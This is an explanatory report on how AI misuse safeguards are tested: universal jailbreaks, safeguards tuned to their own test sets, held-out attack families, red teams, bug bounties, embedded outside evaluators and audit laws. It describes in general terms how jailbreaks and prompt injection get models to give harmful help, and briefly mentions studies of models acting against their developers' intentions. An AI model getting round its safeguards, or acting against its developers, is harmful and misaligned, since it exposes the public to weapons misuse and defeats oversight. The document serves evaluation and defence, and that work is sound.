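# Held-out tests, fresh red teams and bug bounties as checks on AI safeguards

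## How safeguards come to fit the tests they are built against

### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text, and some of what they learn could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Their developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures to stop a deployed model from giving harmful help. Only testing can show whether the safeguards work, but the developer's own tests are less reliable because the developer has usually used the same tests to build the safeguards.

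*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, sorts safeguards by what they do. System safeguards keep people who already have access to a model from getting harmful behaviour out of it. They include refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline certain requests, and classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. Access safeguards keep dangerous users from reaching the model at all. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two kinds effective as attackers learn.

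A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks extract one bad answer and fail on the next question. Developers worry far more about universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Claude's developer Anthropic, explains why in the case of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. People without training cannot check a technical answer, so they need a source that is dependably right. They also need help with most of the many steps involved, in enough detail to work from. A single leaked answer rarely provides all this, but a universal jailbreak does, because it in effect removes the model's safeguards.

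Sharma and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simple model of a multi-step process. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, which is roughly what their most successful tester achieved. Over ten independent steps, the chance of getting ten detailed answers is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. With a dependable universal jailbreak, it is close to 100%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real steps are not independent and real attackers try again.

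### The tuning loop

Nobody can list every way of asking for something harmful in advance, so developers build safeguards by repeatedly testing and repairing them. The team first collects attack prompts: known jailbreaks, attempts by a red team (people or programs hired to break the safeguards), and machine-made variations on both. These prompts form the development set, which the builders see and use while they improve the safeguards. The team runs the set against the system and records the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get harmful help. It sorts the failures by technique and fixes what it can by writing rules that catch the offending patterns or retraining a classifier on the failures. Then it runs the set again, along with a batch of harmless requests to check that the fixes have not made the model useless to ordinary people. The company releases the product once the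 score meets its target.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard built in response to known attacks. Anthropic attacked its previous classifiers, found two classes of jailbreak that got past them, and designed a new classifier with both in mind. Red teamers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries to the old design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one, about half the rate. This was a better test than re-running old prompts because the red teamers could invent attacks against the new design. But the counts are so small that, if both designs had the same failure rate, a split at least this favourable to the new one would still occur about one time in four.

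Repairs like these can improve a safeguard, but the score on the development set overstates how much. The team repairs the failures it sees in the set and keeps a repair if the score goes up. A repair that blocks a general technique raises the score by the same amount as one that blocks only the fifty wordings in the set. Teams also tune settings on their own prompts. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds of their improved classifiers by searching for the combination that caught the most jailbreaks in their dataset, within limits on how many harmless requests the system could refuse. A team that stops as soon as its score passes will sometimes have passed by chance.

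In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how well repairs to safeguards carry over to new variants of known attacks. They gave each defence one successful example from each of six jailbreak strategies, along with imitations written by a language model to train on. Their best method, retraining a classifier, cut the success rate of the same strategies by 99.6% on average. It cut the success rate of unseen variants by 93.6%, leaving about 6% of the original rate instead of 0.4%. Written rules also worked well on familiar attacks but lost much more of their effect on the variants. All the variants came from strategies the defences had already met, so the test was fairly easy.

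### An invented example: ten families and an eleventh

In a hypothetical example, a developer has a development set of 500 prompts, fifty from each of ten attack families. A family is a group of jailbreaks that share a technique. At the start, 200 of the prompts get harmful help, an attack success rate of 40%. The team goes through the loop six times. After the sixth round, only five prompts still get harmful help, so the safeguards block 99% of the set, and the developer ships the product.

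There is an eleventh family of attacks that nobody on the team has thought of. It got through 70% of the time before the repairs and now gets through 60% of the time, because a few of the repairs happened to help. Failures on this family have fallen by a seventh, compared with a factor of forty on the development set.

The safeguard's real protection depends on who attacks it. If attempts were spread evenly across all eleven families, about 6.4% would succeed, more than six times the 1% that the team measured. But attackers drop techniques that fail and share those that work, so closing off the other ten families will increase the eleventh's share of attempts after release. Someone who knows the eleventh technique succeeds 60% of the time on the first try, and about 94% of the time within three tries if the tries are independent. Testing ten thousand more prompts from the original ten families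 would measure the 99% block rate to within a fraction of a point, but it would neither reveal nor reduce the 60% success rate.

Developers can check whether a safeguard does worse on unfamiliar attacks by leaving a whole family of attacks out of its development and then testing it on that family. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) does this with detectors that guard AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. In one set of runs, every kind of attack appears in both the training data and the test, and the paper treats the result as a measure of how well the detector fits the dataset. In the other set, each of seven attack families in turn appears only in the test, which gives what the paper calls "the deployment-relevant number".

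Researchers have measured widely varying gaps between how safeguards perform on familiar tests and on new ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available classifiers on 1,300 prompts, mostly from public test collections, and on 145 prompts written for the study. The best performer on the public prompts, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, judged 91.0% of them correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The smallest drop was 6.5 points, for an IBM classifier that did poorly on both sets. Young notes that the classifiers may have seen the public prompts in training, or that the new prompts, which are few and differ in style, may simply be harder.

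The mix of prompts also skews the comparison. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so a classifier that lets nearly everything through scores much higher on the public set even if it was never fitted to it. On Young's figures, this difference seems to account for nearly all of the 26-point drop for Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B classifier, but it does not account for Qwen3Guard's drop.

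OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 show how much a score depends on the choice of test. They come from the neighbouring field of prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads while working for somebody else. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an AI system to write such attacks and used them in training GPT-5.6. They warn that models "can quickly overfit to the specific attack patterns" in a limited collection, so they trained on the weaker half of a pool of attacks and tested on the stronger half. They also held out whole datasets and one whole domain of work. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a set that people had written for a 2025 competition, but its resistance on the held-out attacks, datasets and domain ranged from just above 50% to 89%. The held-out tests were harder by design, so the difference doesn't measure overfitting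 alone, but a buyer who saw only the competition result would overestimate the model's resistance.

Safeguards do not always perform much worse on attacks they were not trained on. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attempts to make a model reveal its developer's hidden instructions. The detector was tested on each of four attack families after training on the other three, and it caught an average of 99.98% of attacks with no false alarms. However, all four families pursue the same narrow goal, and harmful requests in general have much less in common for a detector to learn.

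### What the model can do and what a user can get

Discussions of AI risk often conflate what the unmitigated model can do, with its safeguards removed or switched off, with what a user can get from the safeguarded system, which includes every safeguard the user meets. Measuring what the unmitigated model can do shows whether safeguards are needed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates the corresponding arguments: a developer can argue that a model is too weak to help with serious misuse, but once the model has the dangerous capability, the argument has to rest on the safeguards.

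The unmitigated model is also the baseline for judging the safeguarded system. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, an attack succeeded if the answer scored at least half as high for harmful detail as an average answer from a model without refusal training. On a sample of the attackers' prompts, even that unrestricted model met this threshold only about 16% of the time, probably because the attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get them past the safeguards. Refusal training lowered the rate to about 14%, and classifiers on requests and answers lowered it to 0.5%. The reduction is impressive, but it should be measured from 16% rather than 100%.

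A successful jailbreak may also leave the model less capable than the unmitigated version. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 49% under one jailbreak technique and 32.3% under another. They take the gap between the two techniques as a warning, since attackers can probably find techniques that weaken the model less.

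A test of the safeguarded system does not cover stolen weights (the files that contain the trained model) or internal copies that run without safeguards.

### What it means to certify

Certifying safeguards means making a claim, with a stated level of confidence, about a named version of the system, a kind of attacker, an amount of effort and a date. A hypothetical example is "With 90% confidence, a skilled outsider working alone needs more than 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons in version 4.2, as it stood on 1 March."

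The claim is about effort because nobody can honestly promise that no jailbreak exists. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but some systems took far more effort than others. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, AISI describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The claim also has to specify the version because effort can differ this much between models.

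The result of a test depends just as much on the kind of attacker. Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper version of their new system through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for flaws they report. After 569,000 queries, nobody in the programme had found a jailbreak that drew answers to all the target questions in as much detail as a model without safeguards would give. But expert red teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks in the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Both findings can be correct, provided each is reported with a description of who the attackers were.

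A claim that a safeguard works should be dated, because attackers keep working after release and have broken some published defences within hours. AISI therefore advises developers to reassess their safeguards regularly.

A certificate of this kind does not show whether 100 hours is enough. That is a question for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* summarises one, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025). In it, a hypothetical developer uses red-team results to estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, converts that effort into risk with a model of misuse, compares the risk with a threshold, and keeps monitoring after release.

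The hypothetical developer's 99% could not support a certificate, because every prompt used to measure it had already shaped the safeguards. Four practices supply evidence from outside the process of building the safeguards. A held-out, or sequestered, test set contains items that the builders never see and that serve only to judge the result. A fresh red team is one whose earlier findings were not used to build the safeguards under test. It can mount adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted to defeat a particular safeguard. Public jailbreak challenges and bug bounties invite outsiders to attack the system, usually for money. Government institutes such as AISI test some models before release.

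## Writing down the claim and separating testers from builders

Before a test of safeguards begins, whoever commissions it should specify in writing the harm to prevent, the attacker and their access, the threshold for passing, the version of the system, and what happens after a failure. If the plan leaves any of these open, the developer can fill it in once the results are known.

### Five matters to settle first

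"Chemical weapons" is too vague a description of harm to grade answers against. The plan needs a list of target questions and a rule for how much detail counts as harmful help. Business Standard reports that in November 2026 Anthropic likewise recommended starting evaluations from a clearly defined question about the behaviour under test. The company also wants graders to judge whole conversations and to fail the model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. A written rule matters even more when an AI system does the grading, because AI graders sometimes pass an answer for including a warning even though it also contains the harmful information.

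The description of the attacker should cover their skill, hours, tools and type of account. If the developer counts account bans among its safeguards, testers should lose accounts as real attackers would. Exempting testers from bans means the result covers only the remaining safeguards.

The threshold consists of a number and a rule for handling doubtful results. The plan should also name who decides what happens after a failure and what their options are. The UK government already described a similar approach in 2023, in which companies set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific mitigations at each one, and are ready to pause development or deployment if those mitigations are missing.

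Freezing the version means the developer ships exactly what the testers attacked: the model, the developer's hidden instructions to it, the classifiers and their settings, the monitoring, and the rules for bans. If the developer loosens one classifier after the test, perhaps because customers complained about refusals, an attack that failed during the test may now succeed.

### AISI's five principles

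AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides the developer's part of this work into five steps. The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template of questions for developers to answer.

1. State the safeguard requirements. The developer turns a usage policy, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks, into a requirement that the safeguards must prevent such use. AISI also advises naming the attackers in question and any assumptions about them.
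2. Establish a safeguards plan. The developer lists and describes every safeguard it intends to use in the deployed system. It can withhold commercially sensitive details from some readers. Protection against theft of the model falls outside the plan.
3. Document evidence of sufficiency. The evidence can include red-team results for single safeguards or for all of them together, scores on existing datasets, and automated attacks. Third parties should either gather evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.
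4. Plan regular assessment. The developer schedules repeat tests after release and updates its methods as the field improves.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the assessment plan are sufficient. The developer combines the two into a written justification, shares it with relevant third parties for criticism, and ideally publishes a version with sensitive parts removed.

These steps are a sound outline, but someone commissioning a test should tighten them in two places. The decision about sufficiency comes last, so a developer could follow the steps in order and still choose the pass mark after seeing the evidence. The pass mark should be set in the first step. The steps also allow third parties to either gather the evidence or assess it, so a developer could hire a firm to run the attacks but still grade the results itself.

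### Six questions about independence

Outside testers can be independent of the builders in some ways but not others, so it helps to ask about each possible tie separately.

Builders who write their own tests will miss the attacks they failed to think of when building. OpenAI describes its contracted lab work as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods. Builders can also fit safeguards to any tests they have seen, deliberately or not. Who pays for the tests also matters, but is harder to determine. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, accepts no compensation for risk assessments, but developers give it access and free use of their models, and a developer could withdraw both.

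The grader decides how to score borderline answers, and these can determine the whole result when a test has few successes. Whether the test is still fresh the next time depends on what the builders learn from it. The rules on who may publish determine whether anyone outside hears about a failure.

The table scores four arrangements from 0 (the developer has control) to 2 (someone else does). The scores are judgments about the usual form of each arrangement, and a good contract can raise them.

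| Question | Separate internal team | Contracted firm | Public programme | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the tests? | 1: colleagues of the builders | 2: the firm | 1: participants write attacks, the developer sets targets | 2: the institute |
| Who has seen them? | 1: the team, which shares an employer with the builders | 1: the firm, but the developer's logs record the prompts | 1: the developer sees each attack as it arrives | 1: the institute, with the same problem of logs |
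| Who pays? | 0: the developer | 1: the developer, by a fee that should not depend on results | 1: the developer, but for failures | 2: taxpayers |
| Who grades? | 0: the developer's staff | 2: the firm | 0: usually the developer | 2: the institute |
| What flows back? | 0: everything | 1: whatever the contract allows | 0: every reported flaw | 1: findings that the developer needs for repairs |
| Who may publish? | 0: the developer | 1: the firm, after the developer's review | 0: often only the developer, under confidentiality agreements | 1: the institute, within its agreement |

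Adding up the columns would be a mistake, because one bad answer can undermine an otherwise independent test. If a firm writes and grades its own tests but cannot report a failure, the public learns nothing from its work. A public programme scores poorly on these questions but can still be well worth running because it brings in a variety of attackers. Even a government institute depends on goodwill when its access is voluntary, as it is under the agreements with British and American bodies that OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) discusses.

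### Access and the embedded evaluators

An outsider who tests only the public product needs little cooperation from the developer but learns little about how the safeguards work. An evaluator inside the company can read training records and question engineers, on terms the company has accepted. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the main sticking point in negotiating those terms is that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to how risky its model is.

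In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same. The two companies have since taken quite different approaches.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Reuters reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks.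 The comparison makes the scheme sound more independent than it is, because bank examiners work for a regulator, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Of the assessments under way, this one deals most directly with the misuse that jailbreak safeguards are meant to stop. But SecureBio is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

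Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. Accenture may not depend on Anthropic's money, but it has a commercial reason to want Anthropic to do well. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

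On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms differ. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project for which the nonprofit takes no payment, and calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access and can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

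Apollo's team of six has four months. OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI keeps the final say over much of the investigation and dictates different terms to each assessor. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, welcomes the work and the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. It points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The four projects mainly examine whether models act against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. None of them tests whether an outside user can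 get past the safeguards on a released model.

Outside evaluators' access also depends on company staff feeling free to talk to them. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this.

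Even when evaluators have deep access, the public may be unable to check their conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. That project predates the September pledge and is separate from it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded "We redacted a lot" and said that publishing the details would help others speed up too. He may be right, but readers then have to trust METR. This is easier because METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. Anyone commissioning a confidential test should insist on the same right.

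### Auditor rules in law and in the White House accord

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, passed the state House by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the results, according to Latham & Watkins. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with specialists in the safety of advanced models. The developer must hand over all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published, Wilson Sonsini notes.

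The audit rules are good on payment and access but weaker on publication. The developer has to publish only a "high-level summary" of the audit report, within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys an advanced model and for five years afterward, but DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see an unredacted copy. The audit is also narrower than a buyer might assume. It covers compliance with the Act and the internal controls that support it, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer could presumably pass by keeping its published promises, even if a skilled attacker could quickly break its safeguards.

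California's AB 1405 requires the state to set up a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct the audits that the law covers without registering. According to the official digest, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not seek or accept a job with the audited company during the audit. They also may not take on an audit if an interest or relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity.

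Earlier drafts barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Legislators dropped both bans, although the general rule on relationships may still exclude a recent employee. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a 2025 draft neither required audits nor prescribed how to carry them out, and the digest of the final law doesn't mention an audit requirement either. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, SB 813, covers how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law.

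In the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Under that wording, the companies decide who counts as independent, who pays and who may publish. OpenAI, for example, says that its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

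### How this stage goes wrong

A developer who sets the threshold after seeing the results can almost always pass. Suppose 14 of 1,000 attack attempts succeed. The safeguard passes if the threshold is 2% and fails if it is 1%, and either threshold would have looked reasonable beforehand. Warning signs include a threshold just above the measured result, no dated plan, and a change of measure between plan and report, for instance from the share of attackers who succeed to the share of attempts that succeed. The simplest protection is to give an outsider a copy of the plan before testing starts.

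The tested version often differs from the shipped one for innocent reasons. OpenAI supports outside tests on early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved before release. OpenAI (2026) also says that some outside cyber evaluations use custom configurations with lowered safeguards to measure capability. Both kinds of test are useful, but neither certifies the safeguarded system that customers get. Readers should be suspicious of a report that names only a model family, omits the classifier settings, or gives test dates from before the safeguards last changed.

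A developer that assesses its own case tends to resolve doubts in its own favour, even if it is honest. The best recent evidence comes from a related question, how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied too heavily on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

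The public version of Anthropic's August report said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company exceeded two overall. After reading the private version, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of that time were low. But its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A threshold of two is little use without a rule for an estimate of 1.97 with wide uncertainty. The plan should say in advance that a result too close to call counts as a failure, and someone other than the developer should judge the result.

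### A one-page test plan

In this invented example, the claim about version 4.2 is that a skilled outsider needs more than 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons. This is still too vague to test, because "a skilled outsider" could mean a typical one or the best one. The plan below makes the claim specific: fewer than one in ten skilled outsiders could find a universal jailbreak within 100 hours. If one in ten could, the chance that 22 of them, picked at random, would all fail is 0.9 to the 22nd power, or just under 10%. If all 22 testers fail, the result therefore supports the claim with 90% confidence, provided that the testers resemble the attackers.

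| Item | What the plan says |
|---|---|
| Claim | With 90% confidence, fewer than one in ten skilled outsiders, each working alone for 100 hours, could find a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons in version 4.2. |
| Harm | Detailed help with making a chemical weapon. Two outside chemists write 20 target questions and a grading guide. A jailbreak counts as universal if it gets harmful help on at least 15 of them. |
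| Attacker and access | An experienced red teamer with ordinary paid accounts, public tools and no inside knowledge. Bans apply, and each tester may open up to five replacement accounts. |
| Frozen version | Version 4.2 as it stood on 1 March: model, classifiers and their settings, hidden instructions, monitoring and ban rules. The developer deposits a digital fingerprint of every file with an outside lawyer. |
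| Testers | 22 people from an outside firm, none of whom has worked on the developer's safeguards or had findings used in building them. |
| Threshold | Pass only if all 22 complete their 100 hours and none finds a universal jailbreak. |
| Grading | The two chemists grade separately. If they disagree, the answer counts as harmful help. |
| Payment | The developer pays a fixed fee before the test starts. |
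| Flow to the builders | Nothing until the last tester finishes. The developer keeps the testers' traffic where the builders cannot open it. |
| After a failure | The developer delays release, receives the successful attacks and repairs the safeguards. 22 new testers then attack the new version. |
| Publication | The firm publishes every round, including failed ones, within 30 days. The developer may remove target questions and attack details. The firm lists each removal and states whether a conclusion depends on it. |
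| Expiry | Six months after the test, or at the first change to any frozen file, whichever comes sooner. |

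## Building and guarding a held-out test set

A held-out test set costs less to run than a team of human attackers, and it can be used to test two versions of a system with the same prompts. This makes it well suited to checking whether a fix works beyond the cases that led to it. Its main weakness is that written prompts can't adapt when the safeguards block them, so the result covers only attacks that somebody thought of in advance. Even for those attacks, the result is reliable only if the items are divided sensibly and the held-out ones are kept secret.

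### The procedure

One person or organisation outside the building team, the custodian, should control the set from the start.

1. Collect the items. The custodian commissions attack prompts from several writers and records each prompt's author, technique, harm topic, date and any source the writer adapted. The set also needs harmless requests.
2. Split them. Some items go to the builders as a development set and the rest stay hidden. The custodian makes the split before the builders see anything.
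3. Lock them away. The hidden items sit where neither the builders nor the software that gathers their training data can reach them.
4. Limit the number of runs. Two per release might be reasonable, one for the decision and one after a repair.
5. Return only totals. The builders learn the attack success rate and the refusal rate on harmless requests, or simply whether they passed.
6. Log every access. The log records who ran the test, when, on which version and with what result, including results that nobody publishes.
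7. Retire and replace items. Any prompt that the builders have seen moves to the development set, and a new one takes its place.

The fifth step is the hardest to follow. Builders who hear that 8% of attacks succeeded will reasonably want to know which ones. The custodian can show them some of these attacks, but has to pay for new ones to replace them each time.

### Splitting by attack family

A random split is usually a poor way to divide jailbreak prompts. Writers and programs tend to produce these prompts from templates, changing the harmful question but little else, so a random split puts copies of each template in both the held-out set and the remaining data.

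Suppose the hypothetical developer with 500 prompts in ten families holds out 100 of them at random. Each family then has about 40 prompts in the development set and about 10 in the held-out set. A classifier that has learned to recognise the 40 will recognise most of the 10, so the held-out attack success rate might be 2%, close to the 1% on the development set. The developer would conclude that its safeguards cope with new attacks, even though attacks from the eleventh family would still succeed 60% of the time.

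If the custodian holds out two whole families instead, the builders never see either technique, and the same safeguards might let through 30% of the held-out prompts. That score is worse, but it is a better estimate of how the safeguards handle techniques the builders haven't seen. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025), a position paper on testing AI models, similarly distinguishes between drawing training and test items from one distribution, which leaves many of them overlapping, and excluding any test item that is too similar to a training item.

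Prompts can also share an author or a harm topic. A classifier can pick up an author's habits of phrasing, and one trained on questions about nerve agents may be reacting to a few chemical names. How to group the prompts depends on the claim being tested. Testing a claim about chemical weapons requires unseen techniques and authors within that topic, and testing a claim about dangerous requests in general also requires unseen topics.

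Holding out whole groups leaves the builders with less material to learn from. It also complicates the confidence limits, because 50 prompts from one family provide a lot of information about that family but little about others. The developer can rebuild the safeguards with a different family left out each time, as in the earlier study of agent detectors, but it will ship a version trained on all the families, which is not one of the versions tested.

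Deciding which attacks belong to the same family takes judgment. A builder who defines families narrowly can keep a close variant of every held-out attack in the development set. The custodian should therefore define the families, and search the two sets for similar wording before the first run.

### The medical-device precedent

Makers of medical software face the same problem with scarcer data. In September 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its current guidance on software that marks possible abnormalities, such as lung nodules, in scans. The FDA recommends testing on images kept apart from those used in development, and preferably on new images for each new version. It warns that repeated use of a test set can unintentionally tune the software to that set.

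Because new scans are hard to get, the FDA will consider letting a company reuse test scans under five controls. The company draws test cases at random from a larger database that keeps growing. It retires images from outdated equipment or methods. It sets a small, fixed limit on how often it uses each case. A firewall keeps the data within the assessment team, so others see only summary results. The company also logs each use of the data, recording who used it, the test conditions and the summary result.

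The FDA also recommends that a company that reuses data report results separately for the reused and new cases, and safeguard testers should do the same. If attacks succeeded on 3 of 300 reused prompts and 6 of 100 new ones, that would suggest the safeguard had been tuned to the reused prompts, although the combined rate of 2.25% would look fine. The agency accepts test sets with added difficult cases, provided that the company does not choose them based on its own software's performance. Likewise, a custodian can add prompts that experts consider hard, but should not pick them by checking what the current safeguards block.

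The guidance isn't binding, but manufacturers have reason to follow it because they cannot sell such a device until the FDA finds it substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A general-purpose AI model needs no comparable clearance in the United States.

Under the FDA's controls, the manufacturer can still hold its own test data. With the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), a shared collection of scans from many institutions, MIDRC holds the test data instead. About 80% of its images are open to researchers and 20% are sequestered, according to *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* (2023). A developer submits a finished algorithm, which MIDRC runs on sequestered images in an isolated computing environment. MIDRC then reports the result to the developer and the FDA.

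MIDRC balances the open and sequestered parts of its collection so that both represent the same patient population. This makes sense for a scanner, which will be used on patients like those in the collection. Attackers adapt, so a buyer of safeguard tests should copy how MIDRC guards its data but not how it splits the data.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is due to begin sequestered testing of AI models under a newer programme in summer 2026. The first tasks in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* concern quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, so for now it is an example of how to run such tests rather than a test of safeguards. NIST cautions that results on so few tasks may not carry over to new ones.

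### AILuminate and ARC Prize

The best-known held-out test of chatbot safety is AILuminate, run by the nonprofit consortium MLCommons. It has at least 24,000 prompts per language, in 12 hazard categories. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, contracted suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and MLCommons divided them into a practice set and a hidden official set of 12,000 prompts each.

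A developer can run the practice test as often as it likes while improving a model. MLCommons' *Technical Users* says the offline version should perform statistically much like the official test. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow only official results to be published, not practice scores. This rule is useful because it stops a company from advertising its development score as a test result.

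The practice and hidden prompts are similar, which limits what the official score can show. If a model does much better on the practice prompts than on the hidden ones, its developer has probably fitted it to the practice prompts. If it does equally well on both, the developer may have built good safeguards or fitted them to the style of the suppliers who wrote both sets. The online practice test also uses the same private grading system as the official test, so a developer could learn what the grader tends to accept. The prompts in the main safety test resemble typical chatbot use, and MLCommons has a separate benchmark for jailbreaks.

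MLCommons (2026) plans to retire AILuminate prompts that measurements show no longer distinguish between systems, and to record who wrote each prompt, when and by what method. Such records would make it possible to hold out all the prompts by particular authors. MLCommons reports that AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 for longevity, against a median of 5 among 26 benchmarks, on BenchRisk, which it describes as an independent framework for judging benchmarks. MLCommons was still building the first parts of the new maintenance system in 2026 and accepts that AILuminate will degrade over time.

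ARC Prize, which tests general reasoning with puzzles, keeps test sets at two levels of secrecy. It uses the less secret one, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, which means sending the tasks to the developers' servers. ARC Prize requires those developers to agree to keep no data, but acknowledges that some tasks may leak over time, and it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, has 120 semi-private tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

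In the 2025 competition, the public standings used the semi-private tasks, and the final ranking, which decided the prizes, used private tasks on machines without internet access. Contestants had to share their solutions before they saw their final scores. ARC Prize notes that these rules exclude models reached through a company's servers, such as GPT and Claude. The most secure test therefore could not include the models that most people use.

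### How secrecy is lost

A closed model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer receives each test prompt in readable form and may log it. A team collecting suspicious traffic to retrain a classifier may then use the prompt without knowing it came from a test.

A contract that bars the developer from keeping test data is the easiest remedy, but the evaluator has to trust the developer to comply. It can also change what the test measures, because monitoring for misuse usually requires some record of conversations, and a strict no-retention agreement may turn that safeguard off. Similarly, MLCommons arranges approved channels with developers because thousands of harmful prompts would otherwise trigger their abuse detection, so tests run through these channels don't measure how well that detection works.

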